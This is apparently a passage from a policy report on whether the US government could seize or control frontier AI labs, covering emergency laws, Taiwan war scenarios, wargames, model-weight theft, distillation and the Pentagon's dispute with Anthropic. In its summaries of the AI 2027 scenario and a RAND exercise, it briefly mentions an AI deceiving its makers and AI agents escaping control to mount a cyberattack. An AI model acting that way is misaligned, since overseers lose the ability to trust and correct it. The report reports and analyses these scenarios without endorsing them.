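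Title I therefore gives the government strong legal grounds to decide who gets an existing model first, but much weaker grounds to decide what a lab trains next. A lab would probably obey under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which the court could grant within days.

### Money, information and cooperation

Under Title III, the government can guarantee loans, lend money and buy goods to expand production needed for national defense. In July 2025 the Pentagon used this authority to buy $400 million of preferred stock in the rare-earth mining company MP Materials, putting the Pentagon on course to become the company's largest shareholder. The government can therefore use Title III to become a part-owner of a company, but only if the company agrees to sell it shares.

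Courts would be unlikely to rule that AI has nothing to do with national defense. Congress has broadened the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" over the years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow calls the act a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. The latest spending supports that description. Officials have set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

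Money is the main constraint on those projects, which draw on a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic raised from its share offering and the accompanying private sale. A loan guarantee also normally requires the president to determine that the borrower cannot get credit on reasonable terms. A prosperous lab would not meet that requirement, though a bankrupt one might. The requirement does not apply during a declared national emergency.

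Title VII lets the government demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony for the purposes of the act. In 2023 President Biden used it to order AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Trump later revoked the order. The government would need to know what a lab is doing in order to control it, but these powers do not let officials change what the lab does. Title VII also provides for a reserve of civilian executives to work for the government in an emergency, but joining is voluntary.

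Title VII's provisions on voluntary agreements matter more to Aschenbrenner's forecast. If the president finds a threat to national defense, officials can invite rival companies to coordinate under government supervision, and the participants gain a defense against antitrust suits. FEMA used such an agreement to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Trump made such a finding on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum on munitions and supply chains quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

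A president could use the three titles together to set up something like Aschenbrenner's joint venture. The labs could share research under a voluntary agreement, cloud companies could reserve computing power for them under Title I, and the government could pay for the project under Title III. The labs would have to consent, and Congress would have to approve the spending because the project would need far more money than the fund holds.

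### The act is about to expire

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026, a date set by a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. It was the third short extension of the act in about a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend the act by five years.

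The Defense Production Act could lapse even if Congress wanted to keep these powers. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that some provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements, have no expiry date. After a lapse, the government could therefore still help willing labs cooperate, but it would lose its power under Title I to compel them.

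### Taking over buildings and networks

Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, jokes that a truly socialist president should read the Defense Production Act carefully. But Title II, the part that would be most useful to such a president, is no longer in force. It authorized the government to requisition and condemn property until Congress let it expire in June 1953.

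The seizure power that Truman considered is in the Selective Service Act of 1948, at 50 U.S.C. 3816, and does not expire. The president can place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the company refuses, or fails to deliver on time or at a fair price, the president can take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and have a government agency run it. The company keeps ownership, and the government pays it rent. Company officials who disobey orders can be imprisoned for up to three years.

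No president appears to have seized a plant under this law, and it would be hard to apply to a frontier lab. The law covers articles and materials but not services, and a court would have to decide whether a model is an article. A general-purpose model that millions of people use is not exclusively for the armed forces, so officials would have to order a military version. Labs also rent much of their computing from cloud companies, which would not have refused an order. If the government overcame these obstacles, it would have temporary operational control of some buildings and computers, and perhaps of the weights stored on them, but it could not make the staff come to work.

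Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 also covers facilities. In a war or other national emergency, the president can close radio stations or put them under government control, with compensation for the owners. He has the same powers over wire networks only during a war or threat of war. President Roosevelt used the section in December 1941 to give a government board power over radio stations. A president might use it to cut a data center off from the internet, which would stop a lab from serving its customers. But a law about communication probably doesn't cover the computers that train a model, so it probably wouldn't let the government run a lab.

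### Controlling deals, exports and secrets

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president broad control over transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Presidents have used it mainly for sanctions. Several labs have taken money from foreign sovereign funds, so the president could block some of their deals, and a lawyer might argue that a small foreign shareholding justifies control over much more. The act lets the president confiscate property only from foreigners who took part in hostilities or attacks against the US. Congress also exempted trade in information, and in 2020 courts relied partly on that exemption to stop Trump from banning TikTok. AI companies would probably argue that the exemption also covers their models' answers.

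Export controls come closer to giving the government operational control of a lab. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive software or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the US can also count as an export, so the rules could keep some of a lab's own researchers away from its work. The law exempts the department's export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review, which makes them hard to challenge. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for everyone to comply with export restrictions, so a control on foreign access temporarily gave the government a veto over release, though the department could not use this power to choose what Anthropic trained next.

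The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret if publishing the patent would harm national security. In 1978 officials imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, but they withdrew it after public criticism. Thousands of orders are in force, but AI labs protect their best training methods mostly by not publishing them, so there is often no patent application to suppress. Even when there is one, an order restricts disclosure but does not give the government control of the inventor's company.

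Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government and its contractors can use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can sue only for compensation. The Pentagon relied on this law around 1960 to buy antibiotics from foreign manufacturers at lower prices. The law treats copyrights similarly, but it does not require anyone to hand over a secret. It would therefore be more useful to the government if it already had a lab's weights or methods than if it were still trying to get them.

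The government can also exclude a company from its supply chain, which is the opposite of taking it over. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and a broader 2018 law, officials can keep a supplier out of sensitive federal systems if an adversary might use its products for sabotage or spying. An early analysis in Lawfare argued that Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk exceeded the statute, though an appeals court later upheld it. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with both exclusion and the Defense Production Act at the same meeting. Rozenshtein points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since exclusion implies that the company's technology is dangerous and using the Act implies that it is essential.

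### Seizing Anthropic with two shares

The Constitution limits what a president can do beyond these laws. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, the steel case, the Supreme Court held that Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Justice Jackson's influential concurrence treated presidential power as strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the president defies Congress. A president who seized a lab without a statute would be in a weak position, partly because Congress deliberately let Title II expire. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, and courts interpret "public use" broadly. The Supreme Court has held that the clause protects trade secrets, so it would presumably protect model weights too.

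If Congress did authorize a seizure, the price might be surprisingly low. Porcaro gives the example of an imaginary company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Seizing every share would cost the government $200 million, but seizing 51% would cost only $102 million and still let it appoint the board and dismiss the executives. The remaining shareholders might sue, arguing that the government had in effect taken their shares too. Their case would be strong if the government shut the company down, but weaker if it kept the business running much as before.

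In this example, each share carries equal votes and an equal claim on the company's value. Many technology companies separate the two. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 61% of the votes. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26% of its stock but appoints the entire board.

Anthropic's prospectus describes a more extreme arrangement. A trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it appoint a majority of the directors. A company set up for the founders holds a single Class F share, with 50.1% of the voting power. Neither share carries a claim to Anthropic's economic value, but together their holders can elect the whole board. Seizing both shares would count as nationalization in the strict sense and give the state operational control, but other investors would keep almost all of the company's economic value.

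Porcaro thinks some compensation would be due, since control of Anthropic is clearly worth something, but he suggests it could be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then seeking. Courts usually measure compensation by the owner's loss, not the government's gain, which supports his view because the holders of the two shares would lose no dividends. Ordinary shareholders would also have a weaker claim than usual, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and because it warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests.

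The discount depends on whether courts would make the government compensate the other shareholders for a fall in the value of their shares. If a seizure cut Anthropic's $1.75 trillion market value by 20%, investors would lose $350 billion. Anthropic's warnings covered decisions by its own trust, and a judge might not apply them to decisions by a government that had seized the trust's share. Porcaro acknowledges that the approach would be novel, that courts might be skeptical and that engineers could leave. He also thinks a seizure is unlikely soon.

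### Why the power to act predicts little

These laws partly support Aschenbrenner's premise that the state has the means to take over. Within days, a president could demand information, restrict exports and claim priority access. Seizing control of a company or funding a merged project would almost certainly require Congress, so piecemeal control is more likely than either.

These laws make a takeover possible, but they are not by themselves a reason to expect one by 2028. The seizure power in the Selective Service Act dates from 1948 and the Defense Production Act from 1950, and for decades afterward the government left private technology companies alone in peacetime. A bill to revive Title II, or a request to Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars, would be much better evidence that a takeover was coming.

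Gaps in the law are also only weak evidence against the forecast. Congress created the government's monopoly on nuclear material within a year of Hiroshima, and a frightened Congress could pass a law on AI just as quickly.

Strong legal powers may make a takeover less necessary. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want through consultation because a company knows they could invoke the law. A lab that agrees under this pressure loses some control over its own decisions, and the government doesn't have to defend its reading of the statute in court.

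## War over Taiwan: scenarios and wargames

A war over Taiwan could give a US president both a reason to use emergency powers against AI companies and the political support to do it. Taiwan makes most of the chips that these companies use to train and run their models. If China blockaded or invaded the island, the companies could not replace that supply for years, and the armed forces would want more computing power just as it ran short.

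### From lost chips to rationing

The Taiwanese company TSMC is the main manufacturer of AI chips. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, assumes that TSMC will still supply more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. That figure does not separate the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan from those it makes in Arizona.

TSMC's first Arizona factory began making advanced chips in late 2024. In 2025 the company raised its planned investment there to $165 billion and told investors that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity for the most advanced chips. New factories alone would not make the US independent of Taiwan, which also does most of the packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Harris and Harris expect moving these supply chains to the US to take years.

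The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At that rate, the US adds about 10% to its computing power each month and has more than three times as much after a year. If a war over Taiwan cut off 80% of its new chips and the remaining supply stayed flat, the US would add only 2% of its original stock each month and have about a quarter more computing power after a year.

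If the stock of chips were nearly fixed, companies and the government would have to compete for it. In normal times, a lab that wants two and a half times its current computing power can get it in about nine months by growing as fast as the rest of the industry. Without new chips, it would have to take that computing power from other users. In a major war, the government would probably decide whether a data center runs a chatbot, a bank's software or the Pentagon's intelligence analysis.

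China would also have more reason to attack American data centers, because the US could not replace the chips it lost. To protect the data centers, the government might station soldiers and intelligence officers in the companies' buildings and restrict entry. Congress and the public would probably accept measures they would reject in peacetime, as they did when Wilson took over radio and the railroads.

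But the government could do all this without taking over a lab. It can already legally put military orders first, and it could ration computing power while OpenAI's managers still decided what to train. Rationing would become operational control if officials used it to stop training runs they disliked or to pick the one lab that could continue.

### What happens in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published story of the US government consolidating the country's AI labs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The team wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and drew on expert interviews and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis.

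| Date in the scenario | What happens | What the US government does |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows officials an AI that hacks almost as well as the best humans | Considers nationalization, but only adds security terms to a contract |
| Later that month | China steals the model's weights | Adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team; launches cyberattacks on DeepCent |
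| August 2027 | AI is doing most of the AI research | Plans how to seize other labs' data centers for OpenBrain and how to bomb Chinese ones |
| October 2027 | The public learns that OpenBrain's AI may be deceiving its makers | Joins a committee that oversees the company |
| November 2027, "race" ending | The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI | Spreads OpenBrain's AI through the government and military |
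| November 2027, "slowdown" ending | OpenBrain switches to a safer model and loses its lead | Merges the leading labs into OpenBrain |

The attackers use insiders' administrator access to copy the weights in small pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. The theft frightens the White House, and officials tighten security but leave the managers in place. A few weeks earlier, technology executives had persuaded the president that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

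The government goes much further in the slowdown ending. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%. A committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, then runs the merged effort. This closely resembles Aschenbrenner's joint venture.

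The plan goes ahead only because the companies agree to it. Their leaders accept token payments, file no lawsuits and get places in the new project. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues say the plan would be a political and legal nightmare if the chief executives resisted.

The merger shows one way the government could take control, but it is weaker evidence of what Kokotajlo and colleagues expected than it first appears. They wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and it has no merger. They added the slowdown ending, which includes the merger, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

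War over Taiwan is mostly a threat in *AI 2027*. Chinese leaders discuss a blockade or invasion in 2026, and both countries move forces around the island after the theft. In December 2027, after the merger has given OpenBrain five times DeepCent's computing power, China considers going to war to stop it, but does not. Consolidating the labs makes war more likely in this story, whereas in the argument about lost chips, war leads governments to consolidate them.

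Some readers thought the scenario should have taken an invasion more seriously. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked for a new computing forecast in which China catches up with the US by cutting it off from Taiwan's chip factories. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, an alternative scenario, has China invade in late 2026 because it cannot get enough chips to keep up. As of early December, China had not invaded.

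*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind …*, a LessWrong post, models an invasion in a few lines of code. It assumes that the US merges its labs as soon as the invasion begins, which multiplies OpenBrain's computing power by 2.5. The model can therefore show how a merger would affect the race with China, but it can't test whether war would lead to a merger.

### How the authors have revised their views

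The timeline in *AI 2027* now looks too fast, though by less than many critics expected. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, counting from April 2025, the theft would happen in early 2028 and the merger in spring 2029, just after Aschenbrenner's window closes and a new president takes office. But political events may not necessarily slow down as much as AI progress.

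In the same update, Kokotajlo moved up his median date for when a lab would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By July, he gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

In the scenario, OpenBrain wins over the White House and gets most of what it wants, but Kokotajlo later told 80,000 Hours that the Trump administration had turned out to be more willing to restrain the companies than he had expected, as its battles with Anthropic showed. This makes operational control more plausible than the scenario suggested. But the scenario's merger depended on friendly relations, and a government that is fighting the leading lab would find it harder to arrange one by consent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with anticipating something like the dispute over Fable,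 the Anthropic model that the government restricted in June.

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and China agree to slow AI development, and each government regulates its own companies while the other checks compliance. The group gives something like this a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo named a war over Taiwan as one event that could end such an agreement and restart the race.

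### What players do in a crisis

In *Intelligence Rising*, a game academics have developed since 2019, players represent governments and AI companies. They use cards and dice, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Beyond human control* (2025) reports on a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, with the game set in 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The team's choice shows how tempting export controls are, but it was the moderator who ruled that the block made an invasion of Taiwan more likely.

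The research organization RAND has run a much larger program. Usually, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a fictional AI crisis, often playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They receive a briefing, discuss their options, get worse news and recommend what the president should do. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports a total in the hundreds.

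*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario most relevant to nationalization. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed the threshold for AGI and asks the government for direct support. Players often favored capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving labs access to classified data. Players also wanted a framework for the government and companies to work together. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

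These choices look more like partnership than seizure, but the company in the scenario is asking for help, which makes partnership more likely. The scenario does not test what the same players would do if the company refused to work with the military.

In another exercise in the series, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) had four groups respond to a massive cyberattack that turned out to come from AI agents outside anyone's control. Many players noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need partnerships with the labs to understand the attack. Their observation supports the argument that a crisis makes the state more dependent on firms' willingness to cooperate.

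European officials could also find it hard to control a company they support. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions in which criminals exploited a model from a company that the government had publicly backed and funded. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it. When an equally capable open-weight model appeared in the second turn, the government lost the leverage it had in the first. A government that invested in its labs before a war might therefore be slower to overrule them during it.

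Conventional wargames cover the fighting in more detail and AI companies in less. In January 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the results of a wargame that simulated a Chinese invasion 24 times. The invasion failed in most runs, but the US and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. American forces also used up their long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. After such losses, replacing missiles and ships might well seem more urgent than reorganizing the AI industry.

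All these exercises can reveal options and decisions that planners have missed. For example, the RAND players disagreed about whether AGI brings a lasting advantage, and a real president's decision might depend on that judgment. Smith and colleagues describe games as a way to explore problems that nobody fully understands yet, and ask what information, capabilities and plans the players lacked.

The exercises cannot show how likely nationalization is. Their designers choose the crisis and the briefing, and the players face no lawsuits, falling markets or angry donors. If all six groups in Predd and colleagues' exercise had recommended nationalization, that would have shown that people with similar backgrounds found the option attractive after hearing the same scenario, not that it was likely in the real world.

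### Would war bring seizures or contracts?

The best argument against expecting seizures is that a government at war cannot risk disrupting an industry it depends on. If a merger caused researchers to resign or left data centers idle for two months, the government would lose computing power it could not replace. A contract would give it access at once and leave experienced staff in charge. Companies might also cooperate, since their employees and investors would have reasons to want the US to win.

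Explicit forecasts also put more probability on cooperative arrangements. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop estimated a 34% chance of a government-led project, made up of 14% for a consortium, 9% for a single contractor, 4% for a government laboratory, 4% for a nationalized company and 3% for legal compulsion. Consortia and contracts make up about two-thirds of the total. The question was not about a war, though, and a war could change those proportions.

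The government did not seize Anthropic when the military reportedly used Claude in Iran in 2026, even though the government and the company were in open dispute. This is a poor test of what would happen in a war over Taiwan, because the fighting in Iran did not cut off the supply of advanced chips and several other labs were willing to replace Anthropic.

Contracts would work less well if computing power became scarce. A company could promise the Pentagon more only by taking it from other customers, and might refuse if those customers paid better or had contracts of their own. The government would then have to pay a very high price or order companies to serve it first. A Taiwan war is therefore most likely to lead to compulsory rationing of data center capacity, but leave the labs' managers in charge of research. Officials might go further if they believed that one lab was close to superintelligence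 and needed all the available chips to get there before China.

How much a US–China war over Taiwan adds to the forecast depends on how likely the war is. Based on wartime cases from American history, the estimated chance of some form of government takeover during a war is 57%. If, for illustration, the war had a 5% chance of starting by the end of 2028, it would contribute about 3 percentage points to the probability of a takeover. With a 20% chance, it would contribute about 11. The 57% covers any kind of government control, so the contribution to the probability of a single state-led AGI project would be smaller.

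## Theft of model weights as a trigger

Espionage could lead the government to intervene in the labs even without a war. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Project* that Chinese infiltration of the labs is "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger". He expects every member of Congress and national security official to have a strong opinion once the infiltration becomes clear. He also expects a government project to follow, because he doubts that a private company can keep out a determined state.

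A theft would lead to nationalization only if a state stole something important, the theft became public, and Congress or the president responded by taking control of the labs. They could choose a milder response instead.

### Why a company might fail to stop a state

The usual measure of a lab's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels, based on the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

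| Level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed requirements for SL5, the top security level. It describes SL5 attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

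Labs don't publish where they stand on this scale, as a speaker noted in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI. Their other statements suggest that they started low and have improved. In his security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner reports that Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 to being at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, where level 3 would be enough to stop North Korea. He thought DeepMind might have the best security of any lab. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard close to SL3 for its strongest models. It aimed to stop criminal groups and Anthropic's own employees from stealing model weights, but explicitly excluded state programs that targeted Anthropic in particular.

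Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority, even after a private crash program to improve security. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10% would require something close to a government project. The government can vet staff, guard data centers, threaten leakers with prison, and provide experts from the National Security Agency (NSA).

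Spies have stolen secrets from government programs, including the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner's own examples of successful spying include copying 22 million security clearance files from the US government and infiltrating an atomic weapons program whose computers had no internet connection. A government project would probably be harder to steal from than a company, but the most capable states might still succeed.

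In 2024 Aschenbrenner worried more about the labs' research methods leaking than about their weights. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that methods are harder to protect because a model's weights are a file, while knowledge of how to train the next model is spread across code, documents and people's memories. A brief conversation can pass some of it on, so protecting it requires close control over researchers, who might leave rather than accept that.

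### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

There appears to be no public confirmation that any state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Harris and Harris report that anonymous lab insiders told them states were regularly stealing leading models, and that researchers at one lab joked about being "the leading Chinese AI lab".

Model weights may have been stolen even though no case has been confirmed. A spy who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may never notice. A lab that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI did not tell the public about a 2023 break-in to its internal messaging system until the press reported it a year later.

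### Trade secrets and insiders

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer was committed by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing in about 2022, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains its models, but the charges did not involve model weights.

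In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

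Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (IANS, 2026) reports that in October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment funds connected to him.

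Aschenbrenner said that Ding's arrest in 2024 probably revealed only a small part of the theft taking place. More than four years after the thefts began, the case has so far led to a prosecution, a short sentence and sanctions. It did not lead the government to seek any control over Google.

An outsider also broke into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023. According to The New York Times, the hacker copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual and did not inform the FBI. The messaging system was probably much easier to reach than the servers that hold the weights.

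### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation has caused far more alarm in Washington than Ding's case. A company opens many accounts with a rival lab, often under false names, sends the lab's model large numbers of carefully chosen questions, and trains its own model on the answers. Its model gains some of the rival model's abilities, but the company never obtains the weights or enters the lab's computers.

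According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to the House committee on China. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied US accusations of AI theft, TechRadar reports.

In April the White House promised in a memorandum to share intelligence about these campaigns with American labs and look for ways to punish the companies responsible, The Next Web reported. A House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess such attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes both steps). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the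 issue with other governments.

The administration has been careful not to restrict too much. In July it accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable but defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory about the campaigns. The advisory named six companies, including Alibaba, according to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

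By mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Another bill that month proposed federal guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass the April bill.

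Labs have done much of the defensive work themselves. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a method they could use to extract the model's reasoning.

### Would stolen weights provoke a stronger response?

No theft of weights has become public, so the lack of action so far is almost no evidence of what Congress would do after one. The government's responses to distillation and to Ding are better evidence. Officials have treated the labs as victims who need information and help, and have directed their threats at Chinese companies. Their promise to share intelligence is the closest they have come to direct security help.

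The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on China take a similar approach in a joint report from November 2026. They recommend building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, tracking where businesses use the Chinese ones, sharing threat information and penalizing illicit copying. They compare the problem to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that the government acts late, but in this case it acted by subsidizing private companies.

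However, these cases probably understate how Congress would react to stolen weights. Labs sell access to their models, so distillation abuses a service they offer to the public. If Chinese intelligence stole a lab's weights, the lab would look negligent, and officials could no longer assume that it could protect its next model. Mahmood told the House committee on China in April that methods of AI theft tend to escalate and, at their most extreme, would involve substantial help from China's security services. If he is right, a more serious case is likely eventually.

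Harris and Harris quote a former official of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies, who said that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, "there would be a significant appetite to shut this all down". He meant moving the most sensitive research out of private companies. His remark is the most direct support for Aschenbrenner's prediction, but it is an anonymous official's guess about how legislators would react. In April 2025, after talking to dozens of congressional offices, Harris and Harris published their claim that China had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Congress did not take over a lab, though legislators may have wanted proof first.

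Another comparison is a recent scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that $10 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips ended up with Chinese companies and the Chinese military, and that the head of one Nvidia customer is an alleged Chinese spy. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and did not think he had ever given her confidential information.

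Nvidia's board dismissed Huang in November and reinstated him 11 days later, saying it had received input from senior levels of the US government. President Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. During those 11 days, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American "Super Intelligence" technology, the administration's name for all AI. Trump evidently had some influence over who ran a strategic company, but he used it to restore the existing management.

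The theft of military secrets from defense contractors may be the best precedent, because Aschenbrenner expects the labs to have a relationship with the Pentagon like Boeing's. Chinese hackers stole data on American military aircraft from Boeing and other contractors, and in 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to taking part. The Pentagon tightened its cybersecurity requirements for contractors over the following years, and Boeing remained a private company. The comparison isn't exact, because a country needs years to build an aircraft from stolen blueprints but could run a stolen AI model the same day.

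### Security rules instead of a takeover

The government could respond to a theft by forcing the labs to improve their security. They might need to be forced because, as Aschenbrenner explains, a measure that slows research by 10% puts a lab at a disadvantage if its competitors don't adopt it, even though the country would be better off if every lab did. A rule that applies to all of them removes this disadvantage and leaves their managers in charge. Aschenbrenner expects the government to eventually "demand a security crackdown", which could mean new rules as much as a takeover.

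Plans for such rules are becoming more specific. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to bring American AI to the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for data center requirements that interfere as little as possible with research. Officials could combine these requirements with background checks and NSA testing, much as they already do for companies that handle classified work.

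Rules aimed at SL3 or SL4 would probably let the labs continue as ordinary businesses, but stricter rules would take more decisions away from them. For security against the most capable states, Aschenbrenner wants data centers with no connection to outside networks, including those that run models after training. Under that rule, a lab could not sell a model over the internet. The government would in effect decide whether to allow a release, and it might become the only large customer for the most capable models. It would then have operational control, even if Congress had voted only for better security.

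A takeover would not undo a theft, because the government could not get the stolen copy back. It could only protect later models, and Aschenbrenner thinks the necessary infrastructure would probably take years to build, whoever was in charge. This makes compulsory security rules the most likely response to a confirmed theft by 2028. Even the fictional government in *AI 2027* responds to a theft by adding security staff.

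Aschenbrenner most fears that China will steal a model that can automate AI research just before an American lab starts using it that way. China could then immediately put thousands of copies to work on a better model. Officials who shared this fear would have weeks to respond, and they might see merging the labs' computing power under government command as the fastest way to stay ahead.

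## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has already had to decide what to do about a lab that refused its military, though it has not yet faced a war over Taiwan or the confirmed theft of a frontier model. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to force the company to comply, then banned it as a supplier instead.

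### The ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' filings, describes the relationship as good at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms of use allowed offensive hacking but always ruled out the two uses that later caused the dispute. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch off a model it had delivered.

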